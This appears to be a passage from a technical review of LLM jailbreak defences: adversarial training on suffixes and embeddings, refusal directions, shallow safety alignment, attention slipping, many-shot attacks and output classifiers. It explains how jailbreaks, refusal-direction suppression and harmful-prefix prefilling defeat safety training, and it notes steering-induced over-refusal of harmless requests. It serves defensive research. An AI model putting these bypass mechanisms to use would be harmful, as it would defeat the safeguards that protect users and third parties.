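The two trained versions of Vicuna-13B, tested at all eight lengths, provide 16 results. Their correlation with the proposed ratio, √M_test/M_train, is 0.97. Replacing the square root with a logarithm also gives 0.97, and dividing √M_test by M_train² gives 0.98. The plain ratio M_test/M_train gives 0.90. The theorem's attack term, which is the fourth power of the proposed ratio, gives only 0.85, though a success rate can't keep rising as a fourth power because it can't exceed 100%.

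A more direct comparison of the square root with the plain ratio uses pairs of settings that give the same value for one of them. Training at length 5 and testing at 5 gives the same √M_test/M_train as training at 20 and testing at 80. The success rates were 11% and 6%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. Training at 5 and testing at 20 gives the same M_test/M_train as training at 20 and testing at 80, but the success rates were 30% and 6%. These results favour the square root over the plain ratio, but not over the other two formulas, which are hard to distinguish from it with only two training lengths.

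The rows of the table also give the theory some support that the correlations don't capture. In the toy example with N = 40, as the attack grows from 5 to 120 examples, the bound rises from 46 to 260 for a layer trained at length 5, but only from 40 to 44 for one trained at length 20. Vicuna-13B shows a similar pattern, with a steep rise after training at length 5 and no rise after training at length 20.

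But the bound never falls as attacks get longer, while some of the measured rates do. After Llama-3-8B was trained at length 30, 11% of attacks with 5-token suffixes succeeded, compared with 1% of those with 120-token suffixes. Perhaps the model had learned to detect attacks by their long strings of odd tokens, which made short ones harder to detect. The toy layer cannot detect attacks, and a rule derived from shrinkage need not apply to a defence that does.

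### Attacks that the models did not train on

The correlation was much weaker for BEAST, and for Llama-3-8B it was not statistically significant. Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not generalise well to others. Another possible reason is a floor effect. If training has already pushed the success rate close to zero at most lengths, little variation remains for the ratio to explain, and the weak correlation would reflect a strong defence.

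Some of the results fit a floor effect. Training on GCG was extremely effective against AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, two other suffix attacks, and it kept BEAST's success rate at 50% or below. But GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B was even closer to the floor, and the correlation there was still 0.76. Mistral-7B's results against BEAST are harder to explain this way. BEAST succeeded in 8% to 13% of attacks on the version trained at length 20 and 12% to 22% on the version trained at length 30, which was worse protected at all eight test lengths. A floor effect can hide an improvement but can't cause a decline, so poor generalisation or variation between training runs is a better explanation.

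Fu and colleagues also trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on BEAST instead of GCG. The correlations were then significant for both attacks, including 0.91 and 0.88 for GCG, which was not used in this training. At a training length of 30, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to around 20%. So the relationship with length isn't specific to one attack, but how well it transfers depends on the attack used in training.

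Two of the seven attacks in the experiments add no suffix. DeepInception uses a role-play prompt written by hand, and PAIR has another language model write a prompt and revise it repeatedly. Training on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens reduced DeepInception's success rate from 76% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on short suffixes reduced PAIR's success rate from 84% to about 50% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to about 25% on Qwen2.5-7B, and longer suffixes brought little further benefit.

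The toy theory doesn't cover either attack, so PAIR's continued success doesn't count against it. The improvement is harder to reconcile with the theory, because training made the models refuse harmful requests that contained no adversarial suffix, which suggests that they learned something about the requests themselves. If so, part of the protection against suffixes may also come from that learning, which the theory leaves out because it treats protection as depending only on the number of changed examples. The results also limit the practical value of the rule, since no choice of suffix length would have protected Vicuna-7B against PAIR.

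### Cost and usefulness

Training on suffixes of length 50 took around 20 hours, 30% to 60% longer than training on suffixes of length 20 or 30. Using the shorter suffixes therefore saves roughly five to eight hours per model. The saving is useful but modest, because suffix length accounts for only part of the training time.

Training on short attacks also compared well with Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful text. On Mistral-7B, GCG attacks succeeded 6% to 11% of the time after training at length 20, compared with 20% to 28% under Circuit Breakers. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences performed about equally well. Adversarial training had an advantage in the GCG comparison because the models had been trained against that attack, but on Mistral-7B it also did better against BEAST.

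Fu and colleagues checked whether the models were still useful by having a judge compare their answers to ordinary requests with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The trained models won less often than the originals, but still won close to half of the comparisons or more. This is where they differ most clearly from the toy model. A toy layer trained at length 20 puts about 3% as much weight on its examples as an undefended layer does, and on unattacked prompts it is barely more accurate than a layer that always answers zero. A language model that had become robust in the same way could not have kept answering ordinary requests nearly as well as before.

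The language models must have learned a more selective defence, probably helped by the ordinary requests that made up seven eighths of their training data. Anwar and colleagues' deeper regression models were similar: after training against three corrupted pairs, they withstood seven and lost little of their ordinary accuracy. The toy theory correctly predicted that training on short attacks would protect against longer ones, but its prediction rests on a kind of robustness that the language models don't seem to have.

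## Training on perturbed embeddings, and adversarial pretraining

A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its *embedding*. *Continuous adversarial training* attacks these vectors instead of the tokens. The attacker may move every embedding in a harmful request by a small distance ε in any direction, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Because vectors can change gradually, the trainer can find attacks by following a gradient, which avoids the vocabulary search that makes training on suffixes slow.

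*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to chat models. Ten gradient steps change the embeddings to make a particular harmful reply more likely. The training objective then rewards a refusal, penalises the harmful reply and separately rewards normal answers to ordinary requests. Each attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that searches for suffix tokens. A weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

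The trained models also resisted attacks made of real tokens. PAIR succeeded against Zephyr-7B 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% of the time after R2D2. A variant of the method without the perturbations didn't make Google's Gemma more robust, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the protection. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that the correlation was computed from only four data points.

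A larger radius made Gemma more robust and less useful, and some settings produced high robustness with no usefulness. Common benchmarks can miss this problem because they don't use the chat format. The R2D2 model did well on them but refused to tell a story when the request was phrased as bluntly as the harmful requests in its training data.

### A toy layer with an embedding matrix

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study why training on perturbed embeddings should protect a model against attacks made of tokens. They extend the theory behind the square-root rule, which they had helped to develop, by adding a matrix W_E to the linear layer, so that each input x becomes W_E x before attention. During training, the attacker may move the embedding of every pair in the prompt by up to ε. At test time,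 the attacker moves the last M of the N original inputs by up to ρ. The labels stay the same in both cases.

Fu and Wang again minimise an upper bound on the worst-case error. The trained layer is

```
prediction = x_q · A · (1/N) Σ y_i x_i

A = Λ W_Eᵀ ( W_E Γ Λ W_Eᵀ + ε² tr(Λ) I )⁻¹ W_E
```

with the same Γ as in ordinary training. Their bound on its error under the test attack has the form

```
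worst-case error  ≤  c_1 · (1 + M²ρ²/N²) · Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)  +  c_2
```

The σ_i are the singular values of W_E, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. (The paper prints M where this formula has M², but adding up the attack over M pairs gives the square. The correction doesn't affect the role of ε.)

The bound falls as ε grows, and Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why continuous adversarial training works. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites the result as a justification for continuous perturbations, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as insight into why they help.

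### Why a falling bound is not yet an explanation

Suppose that the inputs have 20 dimensions and identity covariance, the prompt has 45 pairs, and W_E multiplies every input by the same number s. The matrix A is then a single weight a times the identity:

```
a = 1 / ( Γ + 20 ε²/s² )        with Γ = 1.47
```

The table gives this weight and the bound, with its constants included, for an attacker who changes five inputs by up to √20.

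| Training radius ε | Embedding scale s | Weight a | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 20.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.66 | 76 |

A larger radius lowers the bound by shrinking the weight on every example, as in the suffix theory. The bound can't fall below 20, but a layer that always outputs zero has an error of 10.

The last row shows a further problem. The radius matters only relative to the size of the embeddings, and in this theory training can change W_E. The proof that the solution is optimal treats a term containing W_E as a constant, so it holds only for a fixed embedding matrix. If W_E can vary, a larger s always lowers the training loss, and training can weaken the attack by lengthening the embeddings. In the limit, the layer has no more protection against changed inputs than an ordinary layer. This matters less for brief fine-tuning,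 since the average singular value changed by less than 2% in Fu and Wang's language models.

The toy model also makes the original question much easier. Its embedding is a linear map, so a change δ to an input changes its embedding by W_E δ. In a language model, continuous training moves the embeddings of tokens already in the request, by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, whereas a suffix attack adds new tokens. Even replacing one token with another would move an embedding 14 to 28 times as far as the training did, if both embeddings had average length and were perpendicular. The theory doesn't explain why training on such small changes should protect against much larger ones.

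The bound also does not cover the loss of usefulness. In an appendix, Fu and Wang varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 on two language models. As the radius grew, Vicuna-7B's usefulness under the original method fell rapidly. They did not compare either model's attack success rates with the formula.

### A penalty on uneven singular values

The bound led Fu and Wang to a new training method. Large singular values increase its numerator, and a very small one reduces its denominator, so they add a penalty that pulls all the singular values towards their average σ̄:

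```
β Σ (σ_i − σ̄)²
```

The argument for raising the small singular values depends on looseness in the proof. With identity covariance, the layer's exact weight in direction i is 1/(Γ + tr(Λ) ε²/σ_i²), which increases with σ_i. Suppose ε is 0.5 and one of the 20 singular values in the earlier example is 0.1 while the rest are 1. Raising it to 1 increases the weight in that direction from 0.002 to 0.15, which gives the attacker more influence. The bound falls from 24.8 to 23.1 even though the attacker gains influence, because it uses the smallest singular value in the denominator for every direction.

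The experiments matter more than the derivation, because a method can work even if its derivation is weak. Fu and Wang trained six chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and attacked each with four suffix methods, the role-play prompt DeepInception, and PAIR. Each attack made five attempts at 100 harmful requests. Utility is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to Davinci003's, adjusted for length. Training with the original method took under 17 minutes per model, and the penalty added two or three more. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the result for the original method, then the result with the penalty.

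| Model | Utility | GCG success | BEAST success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7 → 65.1 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 14.4 → 16.2 | 7.8 → 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 → 29.1 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 5.0 → 6.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5 → 65.8 | 23.6 → 15.6 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 13.4 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7 → 29.7 | 3.4 → 2.4 | 4.4 → 9.0 | 5.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1 → 74.1 | 20.6 → 16.8 | 21.2 → 15.4 | 15.2 → 13.6 |
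| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 40.4 | 18.0 → 16.0 | 11.2 → 10.4 | 4.4 → 3.6 |

Llama-2 improved most clearly, with fewer successful attacks and similar utility, and Qwen2.5 improved less. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but somewhat easier to attack. Llama-3.1 lost a third of its utility, and BEAST succeeded against it twice as often. Fu and Wang describe the overall result as a better trade-off between robustness and utility, which is fair for some models but not for Llama-3.1.

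The comparison can't show that singular values caused any of these changes, because the two methods also differed in α, the weight on the safety part of the objective, which was 0.5 in the original method and 0.1 in the new one. Putting less weight on safety should make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. Utility was sensitive to such settings. Under the original method, changing only the thresholds at which the safety losses stop counting raised Vicuna's utility from 23.6% to 36.7%.

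A lower α doesn't explain the gains in robustness for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 as easily. The penalty may have helped, but differences between training runs could also be responsible. The paper gives two success rates for BEAST on Qwen2.5 with the same settings, 15.4% in one table and 10.4% in another. That gap is almost as large as the improvement over the original method.

Varying β doesn't settle what effect the penalty has. On Vicuna, utility was 59.0% at β = 0.2 and 59.7% at β = 1, while GCG's success rate was 13.8% and 16.2%. Neither changed steadily between those values, and Qwen2.5 showed no clear trend. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels out changes in β by rescaling gradients. This could happen if the penalty already dominated the gradient in the embedding layer, but then only a run with β = 0 would show the penalty's effect.

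The appendix has no such run, and none in which the two methods use the same α. It shows that the penalty made the singular values more even, though Fu and Wang say the change may have been too small. A controlled comparison would require training each model at both values of α, with and without the penalty, and repeating each run several times.

### Robustness from pretraining

Continuous training takes less compute than standard adversarial training, but developers still have to repeat it for each model or task. In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) ask whether a model could instead learn robustness once, in pretraining, and keep it when it learns new tasks from its prompt. Their attacker also differs, changing only the query and leaving the demonstrations clean.

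The model is a single linear layer that classifies inputs as +1 or −1. In each training task, one feature of the input equals the label, while the others agree with the label only weakly. The attacker may shift every feature of the query by up to ε. After ordinary training, the layer adds up all the query's features with equal weight. After adversarial training, it gives more weight to features that agreed strongly with the label in the demonstrations.

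For example, suppose a new task has 10 strong features of size 1 and 90 weak ones of size 0.1, and ε is 0.2. If every feature has weight 1, the evidence for the right label is 10 + 9 = 19, but shifting all 100 features by 0.2 removes 20, so the answer is wrong. If each feature's weight equals its size, the evidence is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. The weights then sum to 19, so the attacker can remove only 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. In a test with these numbers, the ordinary layer was right 100% of the time on clean queries and 0% on attacked ones. The adversarially trained layer was right 99% of the time on clean queries and 95% on attacked ones.

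This defence is more selective than the shrinkage in the suffix theory. Only the sign of the output matters in classification, so reducing every weight equally would achieve nothing. But if the attack is strong enough, the best layer again outputs zero for every prompt. With a very large number of weak features, this happens even for small attacks. A simple rule that follows the sign of the largest feature would withstand those attacks on the training tasks, but a single linear layer can't implement it.

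Kumano and colleagues also tested such layers on pairs of image classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 4% to 72% on handwritten digits, but only from 21% to 34% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by one percentage point for the digits and four for the photographs.

### Optimal robustness on new tasks

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, later proved a much stronger result for multi-layer linear transformers. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. Each task applies a new random rotation to both classes, which the model has to work out from the demonstrations. The attacker can move the query by a total distance of up to R, which must be less than the length of μ.

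Leaving out the rotation, the best possible classifier under attack takes the sign of w·x, where

```
w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ        and τ solves   τ |(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ| = R
```

Without an attack, τ is zero and the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, which favour features that vary little. As R grows, τ grows too, and the classifier relies more on features with large averages, which are harder for an attacker to reverse.

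Suppose there are two features, one with average 1 and variance 1 and the other with average 0.2 and variance 0.01, and the attacker can move the query by 0.5. Solving for τ gives about 0.85.

| Classifier | Weights | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | (1, 20) | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Best under attack | (0.54, 0.23) | 14% | 29% |

The first classifier depends almost entirely on the second feature because it is very reliable, but the feature is small enough for the attacker to reverse easily. The robust classifier uses it much less and makes about ten times as many mistakes on clean queries.

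Kumano proved that adversarial pretraining finds the robust classifier for each new task. With T training tasks and N demonstrations per task, the error exceeds the lowest possible error under attack by at most order 1/√T + 1/N. The proof requires at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions that contribute to μ. Each layer can multiply by the demonstrations' covariance Σ once more, so L layers can combine the terms μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust weights need r of these terms.

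Ordinary pretraining fails to make the model robust even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, because more data brings the model closer to the best classifier for clean queries. That classifier points in a different direction from the robust one whenever there is an attack and r is at least two.

Robustness also has drawbacks that more pretraining doesn't remove. Clean accuracy can remain lower even with unlimited data. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, a model needs one demonstration for ordinary prediction but on the order of √d for robust prediction, where d is the number of features.

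The main theorem assumes that training finds the best weights. Kumano proved this for gradient descent in very small steps, but only for a two-layer model with r no greater than two, in which just the last layer's scoring matrix is trained. In simulations with 100 features and r = 10, a ten-layer model trained adversarially with a standard optimiser essentially reached the lowest possible error under attack. A two-layer model came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. A ten-layer model trained without attacks remained far from the optimum.

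Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on image classification and tested them on classes that they had not seen in training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

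Both predictions about accuracy held beyond linear attention and Gaussian data. But the models were small, and each task had only two classes. In the theorem, an "unseen" task is only a new rotation of a familiar problem, with the same μ and Σ. A new kind of harmful request may differ from earlier ones by more than a rotation.

### What a language-model test would need

Neither paper on adversarial pretraining tested a language model, and Kumano says the method's practical value at the scale of modern pretraining is unknown. The method also assumes clean demonstrations, which excludes hijacking and many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker writes the examples. Anwar and colleagues did train small regression models on corrupted demonstrations. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* extends the idea to models that learn from rewards in their context, training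 them against a population of attackers that falsify those rewards.

In the closest safety problem, the developer controls the examples and the user controls the request. For example, a developer might put several refusals of a new type of request in the prompt and want the model to refuse reworded versions too. To test the theory, researchers could pretrain two language models that differ only in whether the final query is attacked during pretraining. They would then use clean examples to teach both models a type of refusal absent from training, and search for the most effective attack on each model separately.

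The test would also need to measure refusals of harmless requests and vary the number of examples. If Kumano's result carries over, the ordinary model should remain vulnerable however many clean examples it sees, while the adversarially pretrained model should keep improving but need more examples than for unattacked requests. Full pretraining may cost too much for a first experiment, but researchers could start with small language models or add the attacks only in the last part of pretraining.

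## What refusal depends on in real models

The toy theories represent a jailbreak as a large error in a predicted number. Other researchers have studied chat models that already refuse harmful requests, comparing what happens inside them when they refuse and when they answer. Their explanations involve directions in the model's internal state, the first few tokens of the reply, and the model's attention to the harmful request.

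### Directions that control refusal

At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these vectors for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous.

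The interventions changed behaviour both ways, so they are better evidence than a correlation. But the direction does not fully account for refusal, even in this study. With the direction suppressed and no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama-2 70B gave harmful responses to 62.9% of test requests. With its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, the rate was 4.4%. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

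Later studies mainly dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived separate directions from 11 sets of requests, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Overlap may partly explain this, since at a cosine of 0.5 a step along one direction is also half a step along the other.

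Refusal of harmful requests still depends mostly on one direction. In Joad and colleagues' tests, suppressing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, although the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), suppressing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

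A model that stops refusing formally may deflect a harmful request instead of complying. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, which at first formally refused every harmful request. With one group of refusal-related features suppressed, 75% of its responses were formal refusals, 15% deflected the request and 10% did neither. A judge that only looked for phrases such as "I cannot" would have counted the deflections as failures of safety training.

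It is also unclear what the refusal direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering a model along a harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it judges the request harmful. A jailbreak could therefore stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful, as *Minionese* (2026) notes in its survey of this work. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the reply begins. The two findings may apply to different attacks.

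Refusal does not have to depend on one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that spreads refusal over several directions, so that if one fails, the others can still produce a refusal.

### The first few tokens of a reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

```
P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)
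```

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that a reply starts badly from 0.8 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that a bad start continues into a harmful answer at 0.9. The overall probability of a harmful answer falls from 72% to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe. But a reply that does start badly is still as likely to become harmful as it was before training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that ordinary safety training works much like this. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

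Starting the base models' replies with an apology and a refusal reduced harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma, without any safety training. When replies started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version produced a harmful response 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

Further training largely removed this weakness. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training examples the reply began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's usefulness barely changed. On the same set of requests, the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. This supports the account, because suffix searches usually aim for a compliant opening. But GCG still succeeded about half as often as before, so shallow training is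 probably not the only reason suffixes work.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why safety training would stay shallow. It assumes that a base model tends to continue a reply in the way it began, and proves that gradient descent then mostly changes predictions for the early tokens and leaves later ones close to those of the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a stronger training signal.

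Neither argument implies that shallowness is a fixed property of chat models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, after training on safety reasoning, the model differs greatly from the base model throughout the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the main change to a stage in which the model assesses the request before it commits to an answer.

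A more basic objection is that a model may recognise that its reply is harmful and continue anyway, so shallow changes in output are not proof of shallow recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the reply went on, though this was clear only at special marker tokens that the researchers inserted into the reply.

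The early tokens and the refusal directions are probably parts of one mechanism. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that restoring a small Qwen model's internal state associated with refusal worked as well for only the first half of a reply as for the whole reply, although no single direction was enough.

### Attention to the harmful request

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) propose that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request. They tested 100 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attack, they divided the attention the request received during the attack by the attention it received on its own. As the GCG attack improved a 60-token suffix over 2,000 steps, the median ratio across Gemma 2 9B's attention heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The other three models showed the same pattern.

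Softmax attention weights sum to one, so adding any text can reduce the share left for the request. That could explain a starting ratio below one, but not the further fall to 0.3, because the suffix's length stayed the same. Arditi and colleagues had found something similar in Qwen 1.8B, where one adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction and a random suffix of equal length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. This result connects the two accounts, but only for one small model and one suffix.

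Hu and colleagues extended their claim to other attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, by replacing part of each finished attack with a meaningless placeholder. When more of the original text remained, the request received less attention and the attack succeeded more often. However, meaningful text may attract more attention than placeholders even when it isn't part of an attack. The many-shot prompts also contained only eight examples because of memory limits, far fewer than the attack normally uses.

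None of this shows that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak. Hu and colleagues tested a defence that sharpens attention, so that the highest-scoring tokens receive more of it. On a set of attacks that had all succeeded, the average success rate fell to 51%. But as they point out, sharpening could also focus the model on the attack text instead of the request, leading to an irrelevant answer. The defence could therefore work even if their explanation were wrong.

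The sharpening defence multiplies the attention scores, by 2.5 to 5 at the settings that worked best. In the toy model's linear layer, this would multiply the prediction and the effect of an attack by the same amount, and adversarial training makes the scores smaller instead. With softmax, larger scores only change how a fixed amount of attention is divided.

### From squared error to refusal

Some quantities in the toy model have rough counterparts in these studies, and others have none.

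| Toy model | Nearest counterpart in a chat model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number | Position along a refusal direction | The model answers or refuses depending on which side of a boundary it is |
| Squared error | Attack success rate | Squared error ignores the direction of the mistake |
| Score of one example | Share of attention | Examples compete for attention with the request |
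| Single output | First tokens of the reply | Later tokens depend on earlier ones |
| None | Safety training and system prompt | Both can oppose the examples in the prompt |

The first two rows suggest how a theory of continuous errors could predict refusals. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) found that requests further along the refusal direction in a model's internal space needed proportionally larger shifts before the model would answer. It also found a flat boundary in that space that perfectly separated refused requests from answered ones, but this is less informative because a flat boundary can divide almost any small set of points in a space with so many dimensions.

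Suppose that harmful requests start on the refusal side of the boundary, at distances that are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack moves every request by the same amount towards the other side. The results are as follows.

| Shift towards answering | Squared shift | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 9 | 50% |
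| 4 | 16 | 84% |
| 5 | 25 | 98% |

Squared error and attack success rise together, but not in proportion. A shift of 3 in the opposite direction would also have a squared error of 9, but it would cause more refusals of harmless requests and no jailbreaks. Fu and colleagues' correlations are therefore limited evidence about their square-root rule, because the boundary can keep attack success from following the rule even if the rule describes the internal shift correctly. They could test the rule more directly by measuring how far suffixes of each length move the trained models along the refusal direction.

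### Gradual movement and sudden compliance

Many-shot jailbreaking could also connect the toy model to the refusal studies, if harmful examples move a request steadily towards the boundary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured this movement in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request and plotted the model's internal state along the two directions in which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most. As demonstrations were added, the state moved progressively from the harmful side to the harmless side.

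Chen and colleagues call the movement nearly linear. But the number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so evenly spaced positions would mean that each new demonstration had less effect than the one before.

They explain the movement by the optimisation view, and argue that harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning on the same examples. Their derivation assumes this from the start, because it defines the internal state after reading the prompt as the state after a gradient step. The formula for the resulting shift also fails to predict the movement:

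```
shift ≈ −(η/N) Σ (effect of the gradient from each demonstration)
```

The division by N turns the sum into an average, so 16 similar demonstrations should shift the request no further than one does.

The models did not always comply even after their states had moved to the harmless side. By 16 demonstrations, both models' states were entirely on that side, but with 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack success rate on HarmBench never rose above 63.5% for Llama or 39.5% for Qwen. One possible reason is that the plot separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than refusals from answers.

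In Bigelow and colleagues' formula for personas, a rise in the log odds from −2 to 2 takes the probability of a matching answer from 12% to 88%. This suggests how gradual internal change can produce a sudden change in behaviour, but their experiments did not involve refusals. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, so some models may lack such a simple internal scale.

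Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found a more abrupt internal change when they studied a jailbreak that spreads a harmful request over several turns. When the context included only the last turn, a classifier trained on Llama 3 8B's internal states marked many tokens of the final reply as harmful. The share usually dropped sharply when they included one earlier turn, and tended to fall further as they added more. They examined only five conversations, and the earlier turns were not demonstrations of compliance. None of these studies tracked both the refusal direction and the refusal rate for the same requests while adding demonstrations one at a time.

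Chen and colleagues got a clearer result when they tested a defence that adds a single example of a refusal to many-shot prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B and varied the example's position.

| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

The toy layer would give the same answer wherever the example appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that the example causes an opposing update that pulls the model's internal state for the request back to the harmful side. But in models of this kind, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request can't change how the model represents the request. The example must instead affect what the model computes next, just before it begins its reply. Refusals on a test of harmless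 requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the model wasn't refusing everything.

### Models and the filters around them

A company that offers a chatbot may also run classifiers outside the model. An input classifier checks the user's text, and an output classifier checks the reply and can block it. A successful attack then has to get past both the model and the classifiers:

```
P(attack succeeds) = P(model complies) × P(classifiers miss it, given that it complies)
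```

Chen and colleagues tested two commercial models, since superseded, through their developers' interfaces. Without the added refusal example, many-shot attacks on HarmBench succeeded 10.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates don't separate the models' own resistance from the effect of any classifiers filtering their replies. A 10% success rate could mean that a model complied 10% of the time with no classifier in place, or that it complied 60% of the time and classifiers blocked five sixths of the harmful replies. To separate the two, a developer would have to run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off.

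The toy theory could at best predict the first factor. Fu and colleagues tested it on open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Fu and Wang tested it on models with 2 to 8 billion. Even if their formulas were right for those models, the attack success rate against a commercial system could follow a different curve. For example, a longer suffix might make the model more likely to comply but also make the prompt easier for an input classifier to detect.

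Model size is a separate source of uncertainty. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so that mechanism is not limited to small models. There is no comparable evidence that the toy theory's formulas hold across model sizes.

The toy theory may also address the wrong attacks for such systems. The same tests included two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded 46.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 57.0% against Gemini, while X-Teaming succeeded 89.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 36.4% against Gemini. Both succeeded far more often than many-shot jailbreaking. Neither relies on a long list of demonstrations, which is the part of a prompt that the toy model represents best.
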